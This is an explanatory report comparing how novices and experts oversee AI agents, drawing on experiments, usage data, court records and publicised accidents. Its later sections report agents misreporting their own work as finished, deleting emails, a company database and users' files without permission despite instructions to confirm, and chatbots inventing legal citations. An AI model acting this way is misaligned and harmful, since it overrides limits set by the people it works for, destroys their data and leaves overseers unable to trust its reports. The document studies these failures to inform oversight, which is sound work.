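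The experts' scores varied widely around their average, and three experts scored zero. Expertise helped little when people did not check the work closely enough to use it. One of the three, who said "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," gave the work to three subagents (further agents that the main one directs), did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

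Some novices tried to make up for what they didn't know by having the agent check its own work. One had agents critique each other, and the designer asked whether the result met the requirements. Graders marked both notebooks 100 percent complete, but neither novice had noticed the leakage. Such a check can confirm that a notebook has all the parts the brief asked for even if the model in it is meaningless. Agents designed to verify their own work also leave many errors. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), one such agent made silent errors in 405 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks, and a different design that checked the analysis as it ran made them in 289.

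Ma and colleagues also planted eight flaws across a plan and a notebook and had everyone review both without AI. The plan was for a study of who had adopted a product, but it excluded everyone who had never used the product. Fourteen of the 20 people caught this. Nobody noticed that the code skipped a cleaning step described in the text, or that the notebook's correlations were practically zero while its written interpretation discussed only what a high or negative correlation would mean. So even without an agent, the experts failed to check some of the written claims against the code and numbers behind them.

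### Comparing the miss rates

Dividing the novices' miss rate by the experts' gives a rough measure of how much expertise helped. The programming counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Comparison | Less expert group missed | More expert group missed | Ratio | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: beginners and advanced | 10 of 12 | 6 of 14 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
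| Programming: intermediate and advanced | 28 of 46 | 6 of 14 | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Data science: model had leakage | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| Data science: person didn't recognize it | 9 of 9 | 4 of 6 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.6 |

The programming intervals are too narrow because they treat every task as independent, although each person did two tasks with silent errors. If each person's two results always matched, the interval in the first row would run from about 0.8 to 4.9. The best evidence that skill mattered is the correlation of 0.34 between skill and fixing errors across all 36 programmers (*p* = 0.041).

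The two data-science rows differ because two novices built models without leakage but showed no sign of knowing about the problem. The agent may have avoided it by chance. The only two people who recognized the leakage were experts who worked as data scientists. This is weak evidence that expertise helps, because even if it made no difference, both people would be among the six experts one time in seven by chance.

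The gap in the data-science study looks narrow partly because experts missed 67 percent of errors, so the ratio of novices' miss rate to experts' could not have exceeded 1.5 even if novices had missed every error. In the programming study, advanced programmers missed 43 percent, so the ratio could have reached 2.3. The data-science gap was as wide as it could be when measured by who recognized the leakage.

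The tasks also gave experts different chances to use what they knew. A good programmer can expose the refund error with one well-chosen test that takes a minute to write. Leakage, the data-science error, inflates the model's accuracy, so the most obvious check makes the work look better. The data-science experts also had only 30 minutes for everything, and three of them had let the agent build the model. "Expert" was defined more loosely in that task too, and included two product managers and a software engineer who had rated themselves highly.

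Another difference is that Dissanayake and colleagues chose the agent's errors in advance, while participants in the data-science study influenced which errors it made. An expert who told the agent how to construct the label could have prevented the leakage instead of having to catch it. The data-science figures therefore combine the chance of an error (*p* in the harm model) with the miss rate (*m*).

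The two studies may not disagree, because their intervals are wide enough that a ratio of about 1.5 would fit both. That ratio is somewhat below the roughly twofold losses in several experiments with wrong medical advice.

### An experiment where expertise made no difference

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, more than the other two experiments combined. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. Participants saw a short, correct function and judged whether an AI-written assertion about its results was correct.

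They accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. This gives a discrimination score (*d′*) of about 0.6, slightly worse than that of the invented "trusting" overseer in the signal detection example. Nine out of ten people accepted one incorrect assertion about a function that lists the items two lists have in common. That assertion would have rejected a correct answer if an item appeared twice in the first list.

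Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of AI predicted how accurately people judged assertions. But the study may have missed an effect because it combined accuracy on correct and incorrect assertions, which could hide an advantage on the incorrect ones. Most participants also had at least moderate Python skills, so there were few novices to compare with experts.

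The experiment also removed one way expertise could help, which is in deciding what to check and whether to check at all. Everyone had to judge every assertion, with all the relevant code in front of them. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing it to an AI. Non-developers, novices and professionals had similar views of the code's quality but differed in how often they checked it. About 45 percent of professionals reported always checking the code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never doing so. People may exaggerate how carefully they check, but in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and saw nine of them carefully review every change.

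When a novice overseer misses an error in a shared software project, the project's maintainers may have to find it. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) compares changes that more and less experienced developers proposed using AI agents. The less experienced developers' acceptance rate was 31 percent lower, and their proposals led to 4.5 times as much review activity. But their proposals also contained about twice as many commits (saved sets of changes), and maintainers may be more willing to accept work from people they know, so the acceptance rate is only loosely related to how many errors the developers missed.

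### Oversight outside programming

Researchers have measured oversight less in other fields. The best figures come from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which PhD-level specialists checked reports that AI research agents had written to answer the specialists' own questions. Each specialist had published in the field as first author, and chose the three of six reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims to check, the researchers hid some with known answers, four unsupported for every supported one. They told the specialists that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

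The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. If any kind of rejection counted as correct, someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80 percent, and the specialists must have accepted between a quarter and a half of the unsupported claims. That is a high miss rate for people who knew the subject about as well as any overseer is likely to. Lack of time may explain much of this, since checking one claim can take hours and a report can contain hundreds.

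AI agents then disputed some of the specialists' answers and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided who was right. Over four rounds, the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9 percent, so they could evidently judge evidence they had not found themselves. Novices might have been unable to do this, or might have done just as well by accepting whatever the better agents told them. The study had no novices, so it doesn't show which is true.

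Knowing a subject can also lead people to explain an error away. Hugie and colleagues observed one biologist who could confirm an agent's warnings about part of an image because they knew an antibody had run out during the experiment. Another, who had five years' experience in the field, noticed some unusually large cells and attributed them to the type of tissue, when the agent had actually chosen an unsuitable method for finding the cells' boundaries. Someone who knew less about tissue might not have thought of that explanation, but they might not have noticed the cells either. This is a single case, and the researchers did not measure how many errors the biologists caught.

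*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person caught 12 percent of the sub-agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. The agents caught many errors themselves, so these figures understate the share the person caught of the errors the agents missed. The person often found problems that required scientific judgment or a look at the experimental results. If agents get better at catching each other's routine mistakes, more of the errors left for the overseer may require such judgment or checking, and novices are probably the least able to find them.

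## How do novices and experts delegate in everyday use?

With Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, people who seem to know little about their task reach a verifiable success about half as often as people with at least a working knowledge of it. Anthropic found this in about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used the agent for their own work between October 2025 and April 2026. That is far more people than have taken part in experiments on overseeing agents. But errors can go unnoticed in real use, so these records are better evidence of how people delegate than of how many errors they miss.

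### How the sessions ended

Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify and who tended to correct whom. Success counted as verified only with hard evidence, which could be a passing test, saved code changes or the user's confirmation.

A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear signs of failure, such as an error message, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. It compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and accounted for whether the user had a software-related job.

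| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

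Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and Anthropic concludes that deep specialization adds only a little to the benefit of a working grasp of a subject. That may be true of getting a result that works, but catching silent errors could take more expertise. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the improvement from intermediate to advanced was almost as large as that from beginner to intermediate, though few people were at either end of the scale.

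Occupation mattered much less than rated expertise. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30 percent of their sessions, compared with about 26 percent for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic points out that managers may be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success and may partly explain their result.

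Experts also got more work out of each message. A typical expert message set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Much of this difference seems to come from the work itself. When Anthropic held constant the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of AI model, each step up the expertise scale added only 9 percent more actions. Four steps would add about 41 percent, compared with a difference of 140 percent in the raw figures. Still, an expert who gets 12 actions back from one message has more to check before writing the next than a novice who gets five.

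### Could the rating explain the gap?

The expertise rating and the success measure it is supposed to predict depend partly on the same behavior. A user who asks the agent to write and run tests looks more expert, and a passing test also counts as hard evidence of success. If novices and experts both got good work from the agent in 90 of 100 sessions, but hard evidence turned up in a sixth of the novices' good sessions and a third of the experts', their rates of verified success would be 15 and 30 percent. Equally good work would then produce a gap close to the one Anthropic found.

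Novices still did worse on the looser measure of success, which doesn't require hard evidence. About 23 percent of their sessions failed outright, compared with 8 or 9 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Asking for more proof therefore can't explain the whole gap.

But the outcome may also affect the rating. If an agent keeps misunderstanding a request, the user may start to sound confused, and the agent may end up correcting them. An expert who types only "fix this" could look like a novice too. Rating people on their first message alone, or testing them beforehand, would reduce the problem.

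Experts ran into trouble less often than novices, and the work in their troubled sessions was worth about twice as much, so it was probably harder. Anthropic suggests that this may explain part of the gap in recovery. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the difference in difficulty could just as well hide some of the experts' advantage.

Abandoning a session isn't necessarily harmful either. A novice who gives up before any code is written loses some time but has no faulty program to use. It is more dangerous for a user to finish a session satisfied with a result that contains an unnoticed error.

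### Errors that leave no trace

The designer's session would have looked successful in a transcript, even though the agent was predicting labels it had made up. The notebook ran, the agent said the notebook met the requirements, and if the designer had thanked it, the session could have counted as a verified success.

Public records of coding sessions also show that agents can succeed at a task and still do harm. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. An AI rater gave 87.5 percent of the sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. Yet the code that developers saved to their projects introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99 percent of it, compared with 0.15 when people and agents had written it together and 0.12 when people had written all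 of it.

These figures come from a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, and not every pattern it flags is dangerous. People may also delegate different kinds of projects than they write themselves. Developers kept 65 percent of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56 percent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say the agent's work could have been better, or people could have checked it less closely.

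The researchers don't report the security results by expertise, and the people who left nearly all the code to the agent were not necessarily novices. The most common type of user in those sessions was the "expert nitpicker", the researchers' term for someone with a stable goal who corrects the agent meticulously. Users objected to the agent's output about as often in those sessions as in the others. This suggests that they were attentive, but probably to whether the program did what they wanted rather than whether it was secure.

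Counting complaints about an agent can make experts look worse off than novices. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They counted a breakdown only when the developer objected to something in the conversation, so they missed problems that the developer fixed by hand without comment or never noticed. Suppose an agent makes 100 silent errors for beginners and 100 for advanced programmers, and each group catches them at the rates in the programming experiment. If people complain about every error they catch, the logs will contain 17 breakdowns for the beginners and 57 for the advanced programmers.

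In the logs, agents seldom corrected their mistakes without being told. Only about 9 percent of the breakdowns had a visible resolution, and in 91 percent of those the developer had to ask for the correction. In 23 percent of all breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying something was finished when it wasn't. This share grew over time even as breakdowns became less common. Overseers who can't read the code well enough to check the agent's report against it may have only the report to rely on.

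### What changes with experience of the tool

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy is often relevant to arguments about expertise, but it measured experience with Claude Code, counted in completed sessions, rather than domain expertise. In the programming experiment, people who often delegated long tasks caught no more errors than others.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for any approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users who had reached 750 sessions. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (the stretch of work that follows one message), compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

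The two trends fit that interpretation, but they would also appear if people got tired of approval prompts. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers who had never changed the settings counted as cautious. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

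The people with 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start. The approval and interruption data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so these people had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study appeared. A clearer test would follow the same people over time.

Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped the agent because they already had what they needed. If the 32 percent figure holds for experienced users, they interrupted to inform or correct the agent in only about 3 percent of turns.

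When other companies built agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise complex tasks less closely even though there is more to check. Anthropic warns that its findings come mostly from software, where people can test an agent's output and review it before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to give up step-by-step approval.

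There is less evidence on professional experience. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. They may have received better code because they gave better instructions, or they may have checked it less. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, experienced developers preferred to direct the thinking when they discussed ideas with an agent, and enjoyed working with agents more than handing tasks over completely. A developer who has already settled the design may reasonably accept most of the code that implements it.

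### How developers answer permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of its plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. These figures describe the use of manual prompts, which Anthropic began replacing with automatic checks as the default in August 2026.

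Most requests are for routine commands, so even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them, and a 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Approval rates for prompts and plans also differ partly because people are judging different things. A user may reject a plan just because they have a better idea. Measuring attention requires slipping in a request that ought to be refused. When Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time.

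Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers, and 47.7 percent of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6 percent said they paid more attention when the agent asked to write or delete files or gain extra privileges.

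Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't reliably take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The actions included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Such actions can do damage that doesn't appear in the finished code.

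Half of the developers also agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A professional programmer who does this is much like a novice with respect to that code, but could have understood it with more time. The developers who found it most demanding to monitor agents alongside other work were more likely to approve such code. This fits the idea that competing tasks keep experts from using what they know, although a survey can't show which came first.

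Developers who knew about the dangers were not more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, but it remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or disrupt operations, also approved without close review more often than other developers did.

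How much autonomy developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28 percent of the variation, while differences between activities, such as planning and testing, accounted for 2 percent. Programming experience might explain some of the differences between developers, but Wu and colleagues, who asked about it, don't break down their results by experience. Salerno and colleagues asked survey respondents how many years they had worked in IT, but say they can't compare the respondents by seniority.

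Among the 18 people Salerno and colleagues interviewed, seniority was a poor guide to how closely someone watched an agent. One senior practitioner refused any command that needed administrator rights. Another sometimes let the agent run and hoped for the best, and a third said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything." A junior practitioner with no more than two years in the field intervened whenever the agent claimed to have done something but didn't show the changes, and had a second agent assess the first one's conclusions.

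## Who bears the accidents?

AI-invented citations in court filings are the only kind of accident with enough public cases to compare novices with experts. In about 60 percent of American court decisions about such citations, the person who relied on them had no lawyer. Nobody seems to have counted what share of all legal briefs laypeople write, so they may or may not be overrepresented in these cases. Fewer accidents with agents become public, and the person who overlooks an agent's error is often not the one harmed by it.

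### Invented citations

A chatbot that drafts a legal argument may cite a nonexistent case with a plausible name and number. The person who files the draft has the same job as an agent's overseer, although drafting is not full delegation. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

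Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database as of October 12. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed the database for Stanford Law School a year earlier, also found that most American cases involved people without lawyers. Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025), says it is no wonder they depend on cheap AI tools when most Americans can't afford a lawyer.

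Whether laypeople are overrepresented depends on how many of them use the courts. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) calculates from about 2.8 million filings, excluding prisoners' petitions, that self-represented plaintiffs filed 16.9 percent of federal civil cases after the release of ChatGPT, up from 11.3 percent before it. Their share was 22.3 percent by the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. For that whole year, Shah and Levy (2026) find a share of 16.8 percent in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, similar to Cohen-Sasson's overall figure. But Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that panelists at a Stanford conference described three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer.

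The choice between these figures can reverse the result:

| Assumed share of court users without a lawyer | Laypeople's rate of database entries, relative to lawyers' |
|---|---|
| 17% (federal cases since ChatGPT) | 7.4 times as high |
| 22% (federal cases, late fiscal 2025) | 5.3 times as high |
| 60% | Equal |
| 75% (the panelists' figure) | Half as high |

Neither the federal figures nor the panelists' figure quite fits the database, which mixes federal, state and appeal courts. Many people without lawyers also never write a legal argument. A tenant, for example, may just turn up to an eviction hearing. Laypeople probably write well under 60 percent of the documents that cite cases, which would mean they are overrepresented, though perhaps by much less than a factor of seven.

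A fair comparison of how well people check AI's work would also need to count only AI-assisted filings. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal complaints and flagged 1 percent from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study that found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that such detectors can wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing and miss paraphrased AI text. They also miss AI use when a lawyer does research with AI but writes the text personally. If laypeople use AI more than lawyers do, the gap in errors per AI-assisted filing is smaller than the gap in the table.

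A layperson's AI-assisted complaint may look better than it is. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories of federal cases. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints that seemed to be AI-written, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest, even though the first group cited more authorities. AI didn't necessarily cause the extra dismissals, since it may encourage people with weaker claims to sue.

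The lawyers' 587 entries are hard to blame on a lack of legal knowledge. Anyone can check whether a case exists by looking it up, and free databases make this possible without a law degree. What people need to know is that an AI system can invent a case at all. Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer, thought Google's Bard was a "super-charged search engine" and passed three invented cases to his own lawyer, who filed them unchecked. (Charlotin's database lists Cohen as self-represented, so its categories are only approximate.)

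Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He told Robert that the decline was largely due to better AI, and that there weren't "that many cases, all things considered". Some of the latest drop may be because he hasn't found the newest decisions yet. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's mistakes also include arguments that quietly hurt the client. Catching these requires understanding the case, so lawyers' advantage over laypeople could grow even as Charlotin logs fewer cases.

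### Four accidents with agents

In February 2026, Summer Yue connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue directs research at Meta on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, and few overseers could know more about how agents go wrong.

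Ahmed (2026) explains in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent stopped following her instruction to check with her. Ahmed mentions "compaction", in which software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more and can lose an instruction in the process. Yue said she had made a "rookie mistake" and had become overconfident after weeks of success with the toy inbox, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

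Knowledge of computer systems could have helped Yue, but knowing which emails mattered couldn't have, because the agent never gave her the chance to decide. An account setting that let the agent read messages but not delete them would still have worked after the agent lost its instructions. A separate copy of the inbox would have limited the damage.

In April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked why, the agent wrote that it had deleted the data, unasked, to fix a mismatch in login credentials. An agent's account of its own behavior isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but the agent was clearly able to delete live customer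 data during a routine task.

Here, too, limiting what the agent's credentials allowed would have helped more than knowing more about car rental or programming. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone, which suggests that the newest available backup was about three months old. The company recovered its data two days later. A recent backup that the agent couldn't access might have shortened the 30-hour outage.

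The evidence for the third accident is a Reddit post that has since been deleted. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote in September that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At about 470 files a second, the developer could not have spotted the mistake and stopped the agent in time, however much they knew about programming. They could have prevented most of the loss by giving the agent a copy of the project to work on, or by keeping a current copy elsewhere.

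William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, did have another copy of his files. He had asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported in November. His expertise in constitutional law had no bearing on the risk of deletion. Of the four overseers, Baude had the profession least related to computers, but he seems to have lost the least because he had a backup.

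These accidents show that expertise in AI or software isn't enough to prevent a loss, but they don't show that domain knowledge is useless. All four involved sudden deletions, which anyone can recognize. If the agent had misstated a Supreme Court ruling in Baude's notes, his knowledge of the law would have been the main protection against the error, and it would probably never have made the news.

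### Why lists of accidents can't give rates

Incident lists count accidents but not the tasks that went well. Suppose a list contains 60 accidents with expert overseers and 40 with novices. If experts delegated 90 percent of the tasks, novices had six times as many accidents per task as experts. If experts delegated 40 percent, novices had less than half as many per task.

Reporting is also selective. Yue's post about her inbox drew close to 10 million views, largely because of her job. An accountant who lost the same number of emails might have told only a few colleagues. If an expert's accident is three times as likely to appear on the list, the sixfold difference in the example should be eighteenfold.

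Incident lists may describe even a well-known accident differently. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says it reportedly tried to delete them. The researcher Kate Crawford told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

*Babysitting AI Agents* analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent not carrying out a task the way the user expected. Of the failures in those posts, 15 percent involved an agent running on without making progress, and 10 percent were false reports about what the agent had done. Such posts help show what can go wrong, but even a large collection may not show how often each failure happens, because people may post mainly about failures that were unusual or annoying.

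To estimate how common each kind of failure was, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users. They asked each user to recall a failure, then described five of the 23 kinds and asked whether the user had experienced them. How often users recognized a kind of failure had almost no correlation with how often it came up on Reddit (0.03) or how often participants recalled it unaided (−0.06). Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

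Participants also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. Only one person in 14 had experienced an agent exposing private information, which might mean that such leaks are rare or that people seldom find out about them. The study didn't compare people with different domain expertise, and it left out cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task. It therefore can't show whether novices suffer more failures or whether they would recognize them.

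### When someone else gets hurt

Yue and Baude were both the overseers and the main victims of their accidents. PocketOS, a software company, was using the agent in its accident, but car rental firms lost access to their bookings. Those firms' customers may have had trouble too, without knowing that an agent was involved.

In court, too, clients can bear the harm when someone they hired makes errors in their filings. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach*, a lawyer filed a brief with two invented cases and about a dozen misrepresented ones. The court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal, so the clients lost their chance to argue it. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, a man without a lawyer hired an online consultant to prepare his appeal cheaply, and the consultant used AI. At least 22 of the 24 cases in the brief were invented. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered the man to pay $10,000 in damages.

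Applications built by people who can't program can also harm strangers. The service Lovable builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. In 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the competing service Replit, examined 1,645 applications made with Lovable and found that 170 let outsiders read users' personal information. The usual cause was a database without proper rules about who could see which records. The builder of such an application could log in, see the right records and conclude that everything worked. To find the flaw, the builder would have to log in as one user and try to read another's data, a test that few people without security knowledge would think of.

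Palmer counted exposed applications, not thefts, and some of the builders may have been programmers. But the case shows how a novice's error can mostly harm people who never chose to rely on an agent. This is also why a builder might not pay for a check. Suppose a $100 security review would prevent a 5 percent chance of a leak that causes $20,000 in losses, mostly to customers. The review is worth $1,000 to everyone combined. But if the builder would bear only a twentieth of the loss, the review is worth just $50 to the builder, who saves money on average by skipping it.

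### Who pays

AI companies' contracts leave most of the loss with the user. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use for American consumers limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Under such terms, someone who pays $20 a month for an agent could recover at most $240 after it made a disastrous purchase, and only with a valid legal claim. Courts don't always enforce such limits, and the limits generally don't bind third parties who never agreed to them. When a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed Lovable's flaw, the company similarly argued that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

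The law also tends to treat an agent's actions as those of the person or company using it. In most American states, software can form a binding contract for someone who never looked at the terms. The journalist whose agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 would therefore struggle to argue that no purchase took place. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

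Professionals face penalties that laypeople don't. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. In an overlapping count, 158 entries had a penalty or fee award, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. An Australian lawyer whose practice software had generated fake authorities lost the right to run his own practice and had to work under supervision for two years.

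Courts often only warn laypeople the first time. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented Americans ordered to pay, one of them more than $66,000. Charlotin cautioned that invented citations were often only one reason for these penalties, since many of the litigants also brought abusive lawsuits. The count is from earlier in 2026 than Vaquill's, so comparing the two can't show exactly how much more lenient courts are with laypeople.

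A warning doesn't make up for losing a case, though. A client whose lawyer files invented citations may be able to sue for malpractice, and the lawyer's insurance may cover the damages, but usually not fines. People who rely on a chatbot instead have no professional to sue. Businesses may also find it harder to get insurance against AI errors. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage.

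Some victims are trying to make AI companies pay instead. Bloomberg Government describes an insurer that sued OpenAI for practicing law without a license. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. If lawsuits like this succeed, developers will have more reason to prevent errors that novices can't catch.

### The moral crumple zone

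The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

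One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Much of the blame still went to the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening.

An agent's overseer can end up in the same position. Someone who approves a command they can't understand has formal control over it but little real control, and novices will do this more often than experts. Yue blamed herself for a "rookie mistake", although the agent had dropped an explicit instruction and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Crane instead blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making them safe.

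Elish's argument is weaker for the lawyers. They chose the tool, had time to look up each case and knew that they were responsible for what they signed. So it matters whether the person could realistically have caught the error, and a court that ignores this may punish a novice for lacking knowledge that the product's maker never told them they needed.

Companies can also avoid blame by saying that "the algorithm did it", which Crawford calls "accountability laundering". She wants audits that trace each step an agent took and establish who was responsible. Without such records, a novice may find it especially hard to prove that the agent, rather than their own instructions, caused the loss.

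### Novices' errors and experts' permissions

The experiments on wrong advice and the court data both suggest that novices let more errors through, but experts' wider access can make the errors they miss more severe. In the harm model, if a novice misses twice as many errors as an expert, the expert still has the larger expected loss per error when wider permissions make a missed error more than twice as damaging. An error in a company's live database could easily do more than twice as much damage as one in a folder of personal files.

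Wide permissions don't always come with expertise, however. A person who can't program can now publish an application and collect data from thousands of strangers, which used to require hiring a programmer. As more people do this, more of the largest losses may come from novices.

These accidents don't show whether novices or experts cause more damage in total, because nobody has counted the tasks or the losses. Novices probably have more accidents per task, while how bad the worst ones are depends more on what the agent can access than on the overseer's expertise. Novices may also be less able to absorb a loss. PocketOS still had customers after its outage, but someone whose only lawsuit fails because of a chatbot's mistake may not be able to file another.

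## Which interfaces help a less expert overseer?

Novices probably gain most from protections that don't require them to judge the agent's work, such as backups, restricted access and automatic checks. Interfaces that show more information can make people accept more of an AI's output, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers have rarely compared novices and experts using any of these designs, so the expected benefit to novices is partly an inference from what each design requires a person to know.

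### Explanations and logs

An explanation helps an overseer catch an error only if the overseer can tell a good reason from a bad one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people who had some experience with used cars, but were not professional dealers, judged whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI that was right 75 percent of the time advised them. Some participants saw only its verdict. Others also saw an explanation, the separate verdicts the AI had reached from the photographs and from the specifications, or both.

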